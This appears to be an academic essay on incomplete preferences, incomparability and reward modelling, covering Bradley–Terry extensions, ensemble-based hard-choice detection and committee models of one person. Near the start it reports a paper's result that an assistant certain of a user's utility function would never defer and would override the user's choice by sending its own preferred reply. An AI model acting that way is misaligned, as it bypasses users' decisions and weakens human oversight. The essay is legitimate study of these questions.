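*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* proves that forced choice can make a rational person look error-prone. The proof concerns someone with two utility functions, such as one for candour and one for kindness. When the functions disagree and the person has to choose, they draw a weight at random from a distribution with mean t and pick the option with the higher weighted total. If the weights stay close to t, then approximately:

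P(x chosen over y) = Φ(lead of x at weight t / (τ × |Δ₁ − Δ₂|))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, τ is the standard deviation of the weight, and Δ₁ and Δ₂ are x's advantages over y on the two values. The formula has the same form as a standard model of someone who has a single utility function and makes mistakes, except that the "mistakes" become more common when the values conflict.

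In the conflicted crowd, t is 0.5 and τ is about 0.058. At the average weight, A+ leads both A and B by 0.25. The formula gives A+ a 66% chance of beating B, close to the exact figure of 62%, and a practically 100% chance of beating A. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the lead, so with these scores it would predict 56% in both cases.

The paper is mainly about how an AI assistant would respond to such a person. The assistant can carry out its own suggestion, do nothing, or defer to the person, who may switch it off. If the assistant is certain of the person's utility function and the person makes mistakes, deferring is never its best action, because asking only gives the person a chance to choose wrongly. A chatbot that had learned a weight of exactly 0.5 for a conflicted user would treat the user's choice of B over A+ as a mistake and, by its own estimate, would do better to send A+ without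 asking.

When people can report incomparability, the assistant compares its actions by Pareto dominance. The paper proves that deferring to a rational person is then never dominated. This guarantee is weaker than it may seem, because it doesn't require the assistant to ask. If A+ and B are unranked, sending A+ without asking isn't dominated either.

The proof also depends on how the person chooses. It assumes that the weights cluster tightly around t, which the paper describes as the weight the person intends to use. But someone who has an intended weight is hardly torn between their values. A person who resolves the conflict once and repeats the answer would not look irrational, but they would appear more decided than they are.

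Older evidence suggests that people do not give a consideration the same weight in every question. Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, review a study by the psychologist Amos Tversky and others about a polluted beach. One programme would clean it completely for $750,000 a year, and another would clean it partly for $250,000. Of 104 people who chose between the programmes, 48% picked the complete clean-up. Another 170 people supplied a missing figure that would make the two programmes equally good, and only 12% of their answers implied a preference for the complete clean-up. Cailloux and Destercke conclude from many such reversals that people often have no clear preference. Some of these people may have had a clear preference that the question distorted, but a developer who used only one of the two methods would not notice that the answers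 depend on the method.

### An experiment on deferring

If forced choice creates inconsistency, people should choose more consistently when they are allowed not to choose. In *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022) tested this in two laboratory experiments at the University of St Andrews. The options were five headsets that cost about the same but had different strengths. For example, some were basic models from well-known brands, while the only wireless one came from a little-known brand. Participants saw all 26 possible menus of two to five headsets. One group had to pick a headset from every menu, and the other could answer "I'm not choosing now".

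At the end, the researchers drew one of these menus at random for each participant, who then had to make a final choice from it. One in four participants won the headset they chose. Winners who had deferred at that menu paid £1 in the first experiment and 50p in the second, while winners who changed an earlier choice paid £4 or £6.

The table shows the share of participants who were consistent, meaning that a single ranking of the headsets could explain every choice they made.

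| Participants | Forced to choose | Free to defer |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 55% | 69% |
| Second experiment | 60% | 74% |
| Both experiments | 57% | 71% |
| Both, minus the share expected from random choices | 57% | 61% |
| Most decisive third | 70% | 72% |
| Most indecisive third | 47% | 78% |

The difference was statistically significant when the researchers pooled the 282 participants from both experiments (p = 0.018), but not in either experiment alone. The last two rows group people by their answers to a personality questionnaire. Being free to defer made a large difference to indecisive people and almost none to decisive people, as one would expect if forced choice causes trouble mainly for people who are torn.

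The fourth row is less encouraging. People who defer make fewer choices, so they have fewer chances to contradict themselves. To correct for this, Costa-Gomes and colleagues simulated people choosing at random from the same menus and subtracted the share who looked consistent by chance. This shrank the gap between the groups from 14 percentage points to 4. The figures for indecisive people, who also tended to defer more, do not include this correction. In a further experiment with lotteries instead of headsets, the two groups did not differ significantly in consistency, although the people who actually deferred were more consistent than everyone else.

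Deferring is also not the same as finding two options incomparable. In the first experiment, participants could try out the headsets before their final choice, so some may have deferred to get more information. That can't explain the second experiment, which offered no new information and in which people deferred about as often. But the researchers also excluded 58 people from the first experiment who had deferred when a menu contained only one headset, where there was nothing to compare. (The results were stronger with these people included.)

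An earlier design by Danan and Ziegelmeyer, which Costa-Gomes and colleagues describe, comes closer to the small-improvement test. Participants choose between keeping both a lottery and a sum of money available until the following week and committing now to a slightly better version of one of them. Someone who values the two equally should take the improvement. Danan and Ziegelmeyer infer that a person does not rank the lottery and the money if they would rather keep both available than commit to either improved version. But that person may simply expect to have a clearer preference in a week.

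### Several utility functions for one person

A reward model with a single score has no way to represent the answer "incomparable", but a set of scores does. Economists reached this result by removing completeness from utility theory. Robert Aumann developed a theory without it in 1962, Efe Ok showed in 2002 how several utility functions can represent an incomplete ranking, and Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Ok worked out a version for choices under risk in 2004. The representation follows one rule:

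x is at least as good as y if and only if u(x) ≥ u(y) for every function u in the set

If every function gives x and y the same score, they are equally good. If some functions score x higher and others score y higher, the two are unranked.

For a conflicted annotator, each permissible weight gives one function. The two extreme weights are enough, because the difference between two replies' scores changes linearly between them. At weights of 0.4 and 0.6, A scores (5.4, 6.6), A+ scores (5.6, 6.9) and B scores (6.4, 5.6). A+ scores higher than A at both weights, but B scores higher than both A and A+ at 0.4 and lower than both at 0.6. This reproduces the person's ranking exactly, including B's incomparability with A and A+, which no single weight could do.

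Each of the two functions here is a way of weighing candour and kindness together. A developer could instead use candour as one function and kindness as the other, but one reply would then rank above another only if it Pareto-dominated the other. This would leave many more pairs unranked, including some that the person finds easy to compare.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* shows in a simulation that a computer can learn such functions from choices. The simulated person had two hidden utility functions and selected both options whenever the functions disagreed. The method recovered each function's ranking of the options from 100 choices. It could not recover the size of the differences, because changing a function's values without changing its ranking leads to the same choices. The method was also given the number of functions to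 look for.

### A Bradley–Terry model with four answers

Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, extend the Bradley–Terry model so that annotators can give four answers. They designed it for comparing sequences of actions, such as two drives by an autonomous car that differ in speed and safety, but it applies equally well to replies. If x leads y by δ₁ on one value and by δ₂ on the other, each answer gets a score:

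x is better: (δ₁ + δ₂) / 2

y is better: −(δ₁ + δ₂) / 2

Equally good: α

Incomparable: γ × |δ₁ − δ₂| / √2 + β

The probability of an answer is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of e raised to each of the four answers' scores. The parameters α and β set how readily the person answers "equally good" and "incomparable", and γ sets how sensitive they are to conflict. With more than two values, the last score uses the standard deviation of the leads, multiplied by γ and the square root of the number of values. With only one value and no "incomparable" answer, the formula becomes Roger Davidson's 1970 model for ties. Removing ties as well gives the Bradley–Terry model.

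The table applies the formula to the three replies, using candour and kindness as the two values, with γ = 0.5, α = 1 and β = 0.

| Comparison | Leads | First reply better | Second reply better | Equally good | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | (5, −5) | 3% | 3% | 7% | 88% |
| A+ against B | (5.5, −5) | 3% | 2% | 6% | 90% |
| A+ against A | (0.5, 0) | 21% | 13% | 45% | 20% |

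The first two rows are realistic for a torn annotator, since the small improvement to A doesn't change the most likely answer. The last row is much less realistic, since everyone in the running example prefers A+ to A. Multiplying all the scores by 20 would raise the share who prefer A+ to 80%, but nearly a fifth would still answer "incomparable", even though the choice involves no conflict. As Drago and colleagues acknowledge, the standard deviation measures how much the leads differ in size, not whether they point in opposite directions.

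The model also treats small conflicts as indifference. For leads of (0.5, −0.5), it gives "equally good" 44% and "incomparable" only 23%, even though weights from 0.4 to 0.6 leave this pair unranked, just as they do A and B. This is partly a result of the requirements that Drago and colleagues impose, which make "equally good" the most likely answer when the leads are close to zero.

Among people who state a preference between A+ and B, 62% prefer A+, the same share that the Bradley–Terry model predicts if each reply's score is the sum of its candour and kindness. The model with an "incomparable" option therefore still contains a complete ranking by total score, and adds an estimate of when people will decline to state a preference.

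### Conflicts that are easy to settle

*AI Agents and Hard Choices* objects to equating a conflict between values with the absence of a ranking. In its example, someone can either prevent the Holocaust or have a piece of cake. Neither option dominates, because preventing the Holocaust means going without the cake, but nobody finds the choice hard. A more ordinary case is a reply that scores (8.5, 8), which is slightly less candid than A but much kinder. It easily beats A at every weight from 0.4 to 0.6.

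Drago and colleagues invite this objection when they say that a clear preference arises only under Pareto dominance. But their formula is more flexible than their description. Suppose x leads by a on one value and trails by b on the other, and β is 0. "Incomparable" is then more likely than either preference only if

γ√2 × (a + b) > |a − b|

At γ = 0.5, this holds as long as the larger number is less than about 5.8 times the smaller. The (8.5, 8) reply gains 5 points of kindness over A and loses half a point of candour, a ratio of 10. So a preference for it is the most likely answer under the model, at 49%, though "incomparable" still gets 36%. The cake is so trivial by comparison that the model would assign almost all the probability to a preference.

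There is a simple way to interpret γ when there are two values. The quantity γ√2 is the width of a range of weights centred on 0.5, and "incomparable" is more likely than either preference exactly when the weights in that range disagree about which reply is better. The range from 0.4 to 0.6 has a width of 0.2 and corresponds to a γ of about 0.14. A γ of 0.5 corresponds to a much wider range, from about 0.15 to 0.85. So γ describes how conflicted a person is, in the sense of how lopsided a trade-off has to be before they can settle it. (It does not determine whether they answer "equally good" instead. At γ = 0.14, that answer and "incomparable" are equally likely for A against B, at 37% each, unless the developer lowers α or uses larger units.)

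When γ reaches 1/√2, or about 0.71, the range covers every weight from 0 to 1, and any conflict can make "incomparable" more likely than a preference, a position that *AI Agents and Hard Choices* rejects. Above 0.71, the range includes negative weights, as if extra candour or kindness could make a reply worse. The model then fails even when the values don't conflict. If one reply leads by 10 points on one value and by 0.1 on the other, the model at γ = 1 gives "incomparable" a probability of 87% and the better reply only 12%. At γ = 0.5, the better reply gets 81%.

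Drago and colleagues prove that γ must be below 0.71 to rule out such failures when there are two values. With three values, γ must lie between about 0.31 and 0.61. With four or more, no γ meets all their requirements, so the model could not be used safely with something like ArmoRM's nineteen scores.

*AI Agents and Hard Choices* also points out that options can conflict and still be equally good. A shopper may be indifferent between three apples with four oranges and one apple with seven oranges. The four-answer model can represent this shopper with a γ close to zero. But it uses the same γ for every pair, so it cannot represent someone who is indifferent about some evenly balanced pairs but torn over others with the same leads. A person might not care whether a chatbot is frank or gentle about their wallpaper but care a great deal when the subject is a sister's test results. A developer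 could perhaps let γ depend on the prompt, as ArmoRM's weights do.

### Training the model and reading its scores

A loss function is convex if it is shaped like a bowl, so that a method that always moves downhill reaches the lowest point. The Bradley–Terry loss is convex in the difference between two scores. Drago and colleagues prove that no model with these four answers can have a convex loss if there are two or more values and it meets three requirements:

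- "Equally good" is the most likely answer when the leads approach zero.
- A preference is the most likely answer when one option is vastly better on every value.
- "Incomparable" is the most likely answer when each option is vastly better on some value, by equal amounts.

The proof considers only pure trade-offs, where one option leads by x on one value and trails by x on the other. "Incomparable" must be the most likely answer at both extremes, so its loss stays bounded in both directions. A bounded convex function is flat, so "incomparable" has the same probability for every x. "Equally good" must be the most likely answer at x = 0, so its probability must fall to zero at both extremes. Otherwise, convexity would keep it below that of "incomparable" at x = 0. The two preferences share the remaining probability at the extremes. If either had all of it, that preference would be more likely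 than "incomparable", so both keep some probability there, and their losses must be flat too. The probability of "equally good" is then also constant and must be zero, which contradicts the requirement that it be the most likely answer at x = 0.

With the parameters used above, the loss for the label "incomparable" is 0.13 at both (5, −5) and (−5, 5) but 1.74 at (0, 0), so it is not convex. The label fits equally well whether A is the candid reply and B the kind one, or the reverse, so training may settle on a solution that fits some pairs and not others. Drago and colleagues' bound on the resulting error includes a term that grows with the share of "incomparable" answers and does not shrink with more data. They give a procedure that finds the best fit for two values, but leave three values as an open problem. Non-convexity matters less for reward models built on large neural networks, whose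 losses are already non-convex in the networks' parameters and which developers train successfully anyway.

Even a perfect fit does not reveal everything about a person's values. With enough varied comparisons, the answers determine the difference between the total scores of any two options, but they determine the conflict between the values only up to a scale factor, because a larger γ can compensate for a smaller conflict. Scores of (9, 3) for A and (4, 8) for B with γ = 0.5 give the same predictions as (7.5, 4.5) and (5, 7) with γ = 1. With two values, the answers also do not show which score belongs to which value, so someone would have to read the replies to find out that one score tracks candour. With three or more values, infinitely many sets of scores fit equally well.

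This affects how a developer should read γ. If independent ratings of candour and kindness are available, a γ of 1 means that the model gets dominance wrong. If the model has learned the scores from the answers alone, the leads of (10, 0.1) at γ = 1 are equivalent to leads of (14.95, −4.85) at γ = 0.5, an ordinary conflict, and the data cannot show which description is correct.

The scale factor also matters when a developer uses the learned scores to train a system. With two values, if the developer assumes a γ at least as large as the real one, any behaviour that is best under some weighting of the learned scores is also best under some weighting of the true ones. If the assumed γ is too small, some weightings of the learned scores in effect give candour or kindness a negative weight. If it is too large, the developer misses some of the true weightings. For example, if the developer assumes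 that γ is 1 when it is really 0.5, trying every weight from 0 to 1 covers only the true weights from 0.25 to 0.75, so behaviour that suits someone who cares almost entirely about candour would never appear.

Drago and colleagues tested the model only on a simulated expert, who compared 20-step paths through a grid of 25 squares. The expert gave 5,000 answers in each of ten runs. When the expert had two objectives, reaching a corner and staying near the top row, training recovered both quite accurately. When avoiding obstacles was added as a third objective, part of the penalty for obstacles appeared in the other two scores, as the theory predicts. The four-answer model itself generated the expert's answers, and the researchers supplied the correct γ, so the experiment illustrates the mathematics but provides no evidence that people answer this way.

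### Would annotators use the answer correctly?

*AI Agents and Hard Choices* argues that an "incomparable" button would probably not work with ordinary annotators. To use it properly, they would have to distinguish incomparability from indifference and from uncertainty, which takes careful conceptual work. Relying on trained experts instead would make the data less representative and, the paper argues, less democratic.

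Existing studies give this worry some support. In their first headset experiment, Costa-Gomes and colleagues asked participants whether they had preferred the headset they picked from a pair, found the two equally good, or chosen for some other reason. They left the question out of the second experiment to keep the instructions simple. Drago and colleagues cite 1990s research in which people put off decisions more often when the options conflicted, and also when they were similarly attractive. Annotators would probably use a "can't decide" button in both cases.

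Annotators may not need to make the distinction themselves, though. A developer could offer a plain "no preference" button, then slightly improve one option and ask again to find out what people mean by it. The table shows how different annotators would answer. The third has a settled weight of 0.5 but cannot detect differences smaller than 0.3 points. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* distinguishes this kind of limitation from true incomparability.

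| Annotator | A against B | A+ against B | A+ against A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torn | No preference | No preference | A+ |
| Indifferent | No preference | A+ | A+ |
| Cannot detect small differences | No preference | No preference | No preference |
| Believes one weight is correct but doesn't know which | No preference | No preference | A+ |

Comparisons like these separate torn annotators from those who are indifferent or who miss small differences, without anyone having to learn what "incomparable" means. They produce the pattern in a single pass, whereas forced choices reveal it only when people answer the same question several times. But they do not separate torn annotators from those in the last row, who think one reply is better but are unsure which. Philosophers disagree about the same point, whether hard choices come from ignorance or from something else, and have not settled it by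 reflecting on their own cases. A developer could ask such annotators whether they think there is a right answer, though many will never have considered the question.

A button that lets people avoid a choice may also attract those who want to finish quickly. The headset experiments discouraged this by charging for deferral, but about a third of the people who could defer still did so, at nearly half the menus. Annotators who earn a fixed amount per comparison would have a reason to press the button whenever a pair looked difficult. A developer could detect this by including pairs like A+ and A, as long as the improvement is easy to see. Annotators who are torn over other pairs have no more reason than anyone else to press the button on these.

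## Whether one person can be modelled as a committee

A developer who knows that an annotator is torn between A and B still needs a way to represent that person's values. They could treat the person as a small committee, in which each member gives candour a fixed weight, and reuse the methods they already have for populations. A group of people who disagree with each other can produce the same labels as a group of people who are each torn, which has so far looked like a source of error. A defender of the interpersonal methods could argue from this that if conflict within a person has the same structure as disagreement within a group, the same mathematics should work for both.

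### A vote among values

Levi (1982), in *Conflict and Social Agency*, defends the comparison in general terms. He counts as an agent any person, machine, government or other entity whose beliefs, values and choices we can sensibly criticise as rational or irrational. He holds that the same standards should apply to all agents unless someone shows that their make-up matters. A person with several moral commitments has to act even though those commitments imply different rankings of the options, just as a government that wants to promote its citizens' welfare has to choose a policy even though the citizens rank the policies differently.

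The economist James Buchanan objected that a group cannot be rational or irrational unless it exists apart from its members. Levi replies that economists already treat families and firms as choosers. We may be able to explain a group's choice entirely by what its members do, but we may also be able to explain a person's choice by events in the brain, and that doesn't make the choice unreal.

Kenneth May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, used the comparison with voting to explain choices that no utility function can represent. Some people in his experiment chose between potential marriage partners in a circle, preferring the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. May concluded that in many economic situations utility theory cannot describe people's preferences even approximately. His own theory predicts such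 circles when people base their preferences on many criteria.

Nurmi's *Making sense of intransitivity, incompleteness and discontinuity of preferences* credits May with this idea and illustrates it with a person comparing three universities, here called X, Y and Z.

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | X | Y | Z |
| Teaching | Y | Z | X |
| Outside impact | Z | X | Y |

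If the person weights the criteria equally and prefers whichever university ranks higher on more of them, they prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Each criterion gives a consistent ranking, and the cycle appears only when the rankings are combined by majority. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same paradox for elections in the eighteenth century.

A vote among criteria can even fail to rank two options. In another of Nurmi's examples, someone judges two political candidates on three policy issues, using five criteria for each issue. Three of the five criteria favour the first candidate on most issues, but most of the criteria favour the second on every issue, so the winner depends on whether the person tallies the results by criterion or by issue. Nurmi concludes that the person may reasonably have no preference. Unlike Sartre's student, though, this person could remove the difficulty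 by deciding which way to count.

Kavka (1991), in *Is Individual Choice Less Problematic than Collective Choice?*, argues that individual choice can be just as problematic as collective choice. Philosophers and economists commonly assume it is less so, because a person's choices accurately reflect their values. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that when there are three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into one complete and consistent ranking while respecting unanimous preferences, comparing each pair of options only by how individuals rank that pair, and never letting one individual dictate the result. The proof depends only on the rankings, so individual choice faces the same problem when the rankings come from one person's different values.

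Reward models cannot represent circular preferences either. Suppose each of three replies beats the next one in the circle two times out of three. The Bradley–Terry model can predict this only if each reply scores log 2, or about 0.69 points, higher than the next. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, point out that such differences must add up to zero around the circle, whereas these add up to about 2.08. They also show that a reward model that can distinguish more replies may fit the data worse overall, because it has more circles to fit.

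Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that a reward model can represent the majority's preferences if and only if they contain no cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. With at least three annotators whose rankings are random draws from a standard model, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 as the number of replies grows. The same mathematics would apply to rankings based on three values held by one person, but those rankings are much less likely to resemble random draws from a population.

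Some of the mathematics of committees therefore applies to one person, but the results depend on how the person combines the criteria. If they decide every question by a vote of the three criteria, their choices will always form the same circle. If they instead follow one criterion at random for each question, their choices will form a circle only a third of the time, and they will answer a repeated question the same way 56% of the time. *Risky decision making*, a paper on choices between gambles, argues that earlier evidence of circular preferences in people was not decisive, because a mixture of consistent preferences could also explain it.

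### Orderings that a reasonable person could have

A committee can also combine its members' rankings by requiring unanimity instead of taking a vote. Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021) in effect do this in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*. They start with all the permissible preference orderings, where an ordering is permissible unless one ought not to have it. One option is better than another if every permissible ordering places it higher, and two options are equally good if every permissible ordering places them level. If permissible orderings rank two options differently relative to each other, the options are unranked.

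Hájek and Rabinowicz add that unranked options can be more or less close to being ranked. It is hard to say whether Einstein or Bach was the greater genius. It is a little easier to favour Einstein over Chopin, easier still to favour him over Schumann, and he was clearly a greater genius than Salieri. They measure this closeness by the share of permissible orderings that favour one option. If nearly all of them do, that option is "almost better".

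For the worried brother, raising A's kindness from 3 to 4.5 would put it ahead of B at 94% of the permissible weights, which makes it almost better than B. A+ beats B at only 62%. On this account, the 62% can describe how close A+ comes to being better than B, and need not be an error rate or a share of the population. The figure depends on whether we count weights or orderings. Leaving ties aside, the weights from 0.4 to 0.6 produce only three orderings of A, A+ and B, and A+ beats B in two of them, or 67%.

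It would be a mistake to treat "almost better" as "better", because it can go in circles. Imagine ten options arranged in a ring and ten permissible orderings, each of which starts at a different option and continues round the ring. Every option beats its neighbour in nine of the ten orderings, so each is almost better than the next, all the way back to the start. (Hájek and Rabinowicz use this feature to resist an argument that a huge population of people with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024), in *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle*, welcome the idea of degrees but think that it can avoid this conclusion only at great cost.)

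In their 2021 paper, Hájek and Rabinowicz explicitly compare an ambivalent person to a committee, suggesting that such a person may have "a group of somewhat conflicting 'jurors'" in their head, one for each permissible ordering. But this is only one way to interpret the model. Permissibility concerns what anyone could reasonably prefer rather than what a particular person feels. If every weight from 0.4 to 0.6 is permissible, A and B are unranked in the divided crowd too, although each member has a firm and reasonable preference.

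Each juror also has a complete ranking, and so has no doubts of their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes earlier work in which Rabinowicz drops this restriction and allows that having no preference may be permissible. Two options can then be related in fifteen ways, depending on which attitudes people may or must have towards them.

### An ensemble with a unanimity rule

In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, the philosopher Kangyu Wang bases a design for AI systems on the jury. The system would contain several reward models with slightly different weights, each set representing one permissible trade-off. It would rank one option above another only if all the models agreed, and would otherwise classify the choice as hard. Engineers already combine models into ensembles, but they usually average the outputs or take a vote, so that the combined result is more accurate than any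 one model's. Wang's design instead uses disagreement between the models to show the developer which choices are hard.

The smallest version needs two models. Here their weights on candour are 0.4 and 0.6, and the table compares the unanimity rule with a majority vote among all the weights in between.

| Comparison | Weight of 0.4 | Weight of 0.6 | Unanimity | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
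| A against B | B, 6.4 to 5.4 | A, 6.6 to 5.6 | Hard choice | Tie |
| A+ against B | B, 6.4 to 5.6 | A+, 6.9 to 5.6 | Hard choice | A+ |
| A+ against A | A+, 5.6 to 5.4 | A+, 6.9 to 6.6 | A+ | A+ |

Requiring reward models to be unanimous applies the economists' rule for incomplete preferences, so it gives exactly the ranking of a conflicted person. Majority vote instead gives the ranking of someone who has settled on a weight of 0.5 and is indifferent between A and B. Whether a committee shows that a person is torn therefore depends on its decision rule.

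Wang presents the ensemble as a conceptual proposal and does not test it. A developer who built one would need to choose its members carefully, because models with weights of 0.48 and 0.52 would disagree about A and B but would both prefer A+ to B. Models trained on the same data from different random starting points might be even more alike, and their disagreements would reflect training errors. Wang similarly distinguishes the ensemble, which assumes that no single set of weights is correct, from robust optimisation, a method for choosing safely when nobody knows the correct weights.

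The committee model also has trouble with equality. Two models with different weights can both score two replies equally only if the replies have the same candour and the same kindness. Wang's shopper, who is indifferent between two different mixtures of apples and oranges, would appear to face a hard choice unless the developer gave every model the same weights. The developer would therefore have to use a single set of weights for trivial questions and a range of weights for serious ones.

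### What the ensemble would fix

*AI Agents and Hard Choices* argues that systems which cannot recognise hard choices cause three problems for alignment. Wang considers the blockage problem the most important. If no precise exchange rate between efficiency and fairness is correct, a developer who has to specify one cannot align a system with those values. This could happen even if all the experts were certain and in agreement, because they might agree that several formulas are permissible and that a particular choice is therefore hard. A system with one formula would treat that choice as easy. The ensemble addresses this problem directly, because the developer can specify a range of rates.

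The untrustworthiness problem is that we may distrust a machine that makes important decisions for us without finding any of them hard. Wang compares it to Sartre's student. If he had formed a preference without difficulty, we would think something was wrong with him and hesitate to trust his judgment. This argument is less persuasive because, as Wang acknowledges, we have long relied on ordinary software that never finds a choice hard. It is also unclear how much the ensemble would help. An untroubled student would worry us because he would seem not to care enough about his mother or his country, and disagreement between two reward models is not a form of caring.

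The unreliability problem arises because the training data record what a person chose but not how they came to choose it. Someone who chooses a holiday in Lisbon over one in Barcelona may have preferred Lisbon all along, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have found the choice hard and then reasoned their way to a preference. The ensemble could represent the difference between these cases, but its developer would still have to find out which weights the person considers permissible.

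Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a similar point about data and conclude that developers should align systems with norms for the systems' social roles instead of with preferences. Wang objects that the blockage problem arises here too, because these norms can conflict. A chatbot that should be both truthful and considerate faces the same choice between A and B. Wang is right, but the objection does not count against every version of the proposal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' three-stage model of decisions can leave two options unranked after weighing the relevant values, so it does not need an exact exchange rate either.

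Wang also sees practical reasons to keep using preferences, since data on people's choices are abundant and the alternatives rely more on experts. Wang objects to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describing incomplete preferences as "bounded rationality". In Wang's view, the term implies a flaw or a lack of information, but a choice like that of Sartre's student can be hard without either.

### Who sets the range, and what happens next

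*AI Agents and Hard Choices* leaves open who should decide which weights are permissible, and the range they choose determines which choices count as hard. A version of A with a kindness of 5 beats B at every weight from 0.4 to 0.6. If the range were 0.35 to 0.65, the same choice would be hard, because B wins at 0.35. The developer has to defend two exact limits instead of one exact weight, and it is no easier to explain why 0.4 is permissible and 0.39 is not.

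For a personal chatbot, it makes more sense to use the range of weights that the user regards as open than the range found across people. In the divided crowd, people's weights vary from 0.4 to 0.6. An ensemble built on that range would classify the choice between A and B as hard for everyone, including someone with a firm weight of 0.45, who would disagree. The range that others could reasonably adopt may be the right one for a public decision, such as how to allocate donated livers. Calling both ranges "permissible" makes them easy to confuse.

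An AI system that detects a hard choice still has to resolve it. According to Wang, people resolve hard choices by reconsidering their own ends until they form a new preference. Wang argues that no known technology lets AI systems revise their objectives this way, and that it might be dangerous if they could. The alternatives are to ask a human or pick arbitrarily. Asking is easy when the user is already talking to a chatbot, but impractical for a self-driving car that faces many such choices on one journey. Picking at random is quick and perhaps fair, though Wang thinks it would be inappropriate for some serious choices.

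Levi gives a reason to be less worried about this. He argues that people can choose rationally while their values still conflict, whereas many theorists believe that rational people must settle their conflicts before they choose, or that the choice itself shows how they settled them. Sartre's student had to make a decision, but he could join the Free French without thinking that this was best, all things considered, and his values could still conflict afterwards.

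Levi supports this with a puzzle from the economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble that offers an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Nobody who maximises expected utility could have both preferences. Levi suggests that these people have not settled whether the first million is worth more than ten times as much to them as the next four. If so, neither option in either pair is better by their own values, and they use another test, such as which option has the better worst case.

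A chatbot could do something similar. Across the permissible weights, A's lowest total is 5.4 and B's is 5.6, so a cautious chatbot that had to send one of them could send B. It could do so without concluding that B was the better reply or that the user preferred it.

Levi applies the same reasoning to groups. Arrow's conditions rule out every way of resolving conflicts between citizens' rankings, but Arrow also requires society to have a complete ranking, which produces the contradiction. If a person can act rationally without a complete ranking, so can a society. Levi's defence of the committee model therefore gives little support to developers who want to reduce either a person or a population to a single score.

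### Several orderings in one language model

Experiments on language models give some evidence that group methods can describe a single chooser. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven open-weight models to compare 50 items in each of four areas. The models had to choose the funnier of two jokes, which of two people a self-driving car should sacrifice, the more populous of two American cities, and the isotope with the longer half-life. They repeated every comparison many times, with the options in both orders and with four versions of the instructions.

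They first tested whether one ordering with random errors could explain the answers. Under most standard models of such errors, if A+ beats A and A at least ties with B, then A+ must beat B at least as often as it beats A. The conflicted annotators break this rule, because A+ beats A every time but beats B only 62% of the time. The language models broke it too, more often than chance would explain. For example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive and the executive before an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman before the athlete. The violations remained when the researchers held the instructions and the order of the options fixed.

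Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture model with up to five orderings:

P(x chosen over y) = sum over all orderings of share × [luck / 2 + (1 − luck) × Bradley–Terry probability]

Each ordering has its own scores, its own share of the choices and its own probability that a choice is random. In most cases, the mixture predicted held-out comparisons at least as well as a single utility function. The improvement was largest for the moral dilemmas and half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and cities.

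The researchers also applied the mixture model to people's answers to the moral dilemmas and found three orderings. The largest accounted for 59% of comparisons and favoured protecting children and pregnant women, while another, at 26%, favoured protecting law-abiding people with high status. The mixture model evidently works for a crowd as well as for a single language model. Because these answers came from many people, the orderings could belong to different people or to the same people on different occasions.

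The factual questions are a reason to be careful about calling these orderings values. It took about three orderings to describe DeepSeek-R1 14B's choices about city sizes. Denver was the third-largest city on the list in two of them, which had a combined share of 41%, and 41st in the most common one. Chawla and colleagues call this "structured confusion". It is a recurring mistake about Denver, not a conflict between two reasonable ways to count people. A mixture can therefore predict a chooser well without showing whether the chooser has several values or makes several errors.

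The results also varied widely between models. For the moral dilemmas, one ordering was enough for Google's Gemma 4 31B, whereas GPT-OSS 20B needed the equivalent of almost four. Yet Gemma's answers also failed the test for a single ordering with random errors, so something other than a mixture must have caused some of its inconsistency. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that errors correlated across comparisons could look like several orderings. Language models also learn from text by millions of authors and feedback from many annotators, so finding several orderings in one model is less surprising and provides little evidence about whether a person has several.

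### Weights have no claims

The philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known warning against confusing a person with a group. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he objected that utilitarianism applies to a whole society a way of choosing that suits one person. Someone may sensibly accept a painful hour at the dentist for healthy teeth, because the same person suffers and benefits. But when one person suffers so that others can benefit, their gains do not compensate the person who suffers, because people are separate and each has a claim to fair treatment.

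Rawls criticised the idea that a society is like one large person. Treating one person as a small society reverses the mistake and gives weights protections that only people need. Suppose a developer sends B to two users with settled weights of 0.45 and 0.55. The second user gets a total of 5.8 instead of the 6.3 A would have given, and can complain that the developer favoured someone else. If both weights belong to one conflicted user, nobody else has gained from that user's loss. The user may miss the candour, but can judge whether the trade-off was worthwhile.

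Many rules for combining preferences therefore lose their justification when we apply them within a person. In an election, each voter counts equally because citizens have equal standing. Research and teaching have no such standing, so someone choosing a university may give one twice the weight of the other. Arrow's ban on dictators protects citizens from having one person's wishes imposed on them. Someone who never trades any candour for kindness may be unwise, but kindness is not a person who can be treated unfairly. Raising the reward of the worst-off type of user, as MaxMin-RLHF does, can protect a minority, but the values within a person have no welfare to protect.

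The values in conflict may still concern other people who do have claims. Sartre's student owes something to his mother and perhaps to his comrades. If he leaves for England, his mother can object that he has abandoned her, but the part of him that wanted to stay has no such complaint. Counting his inclinations fairly would not ensure that he treats her fairly.

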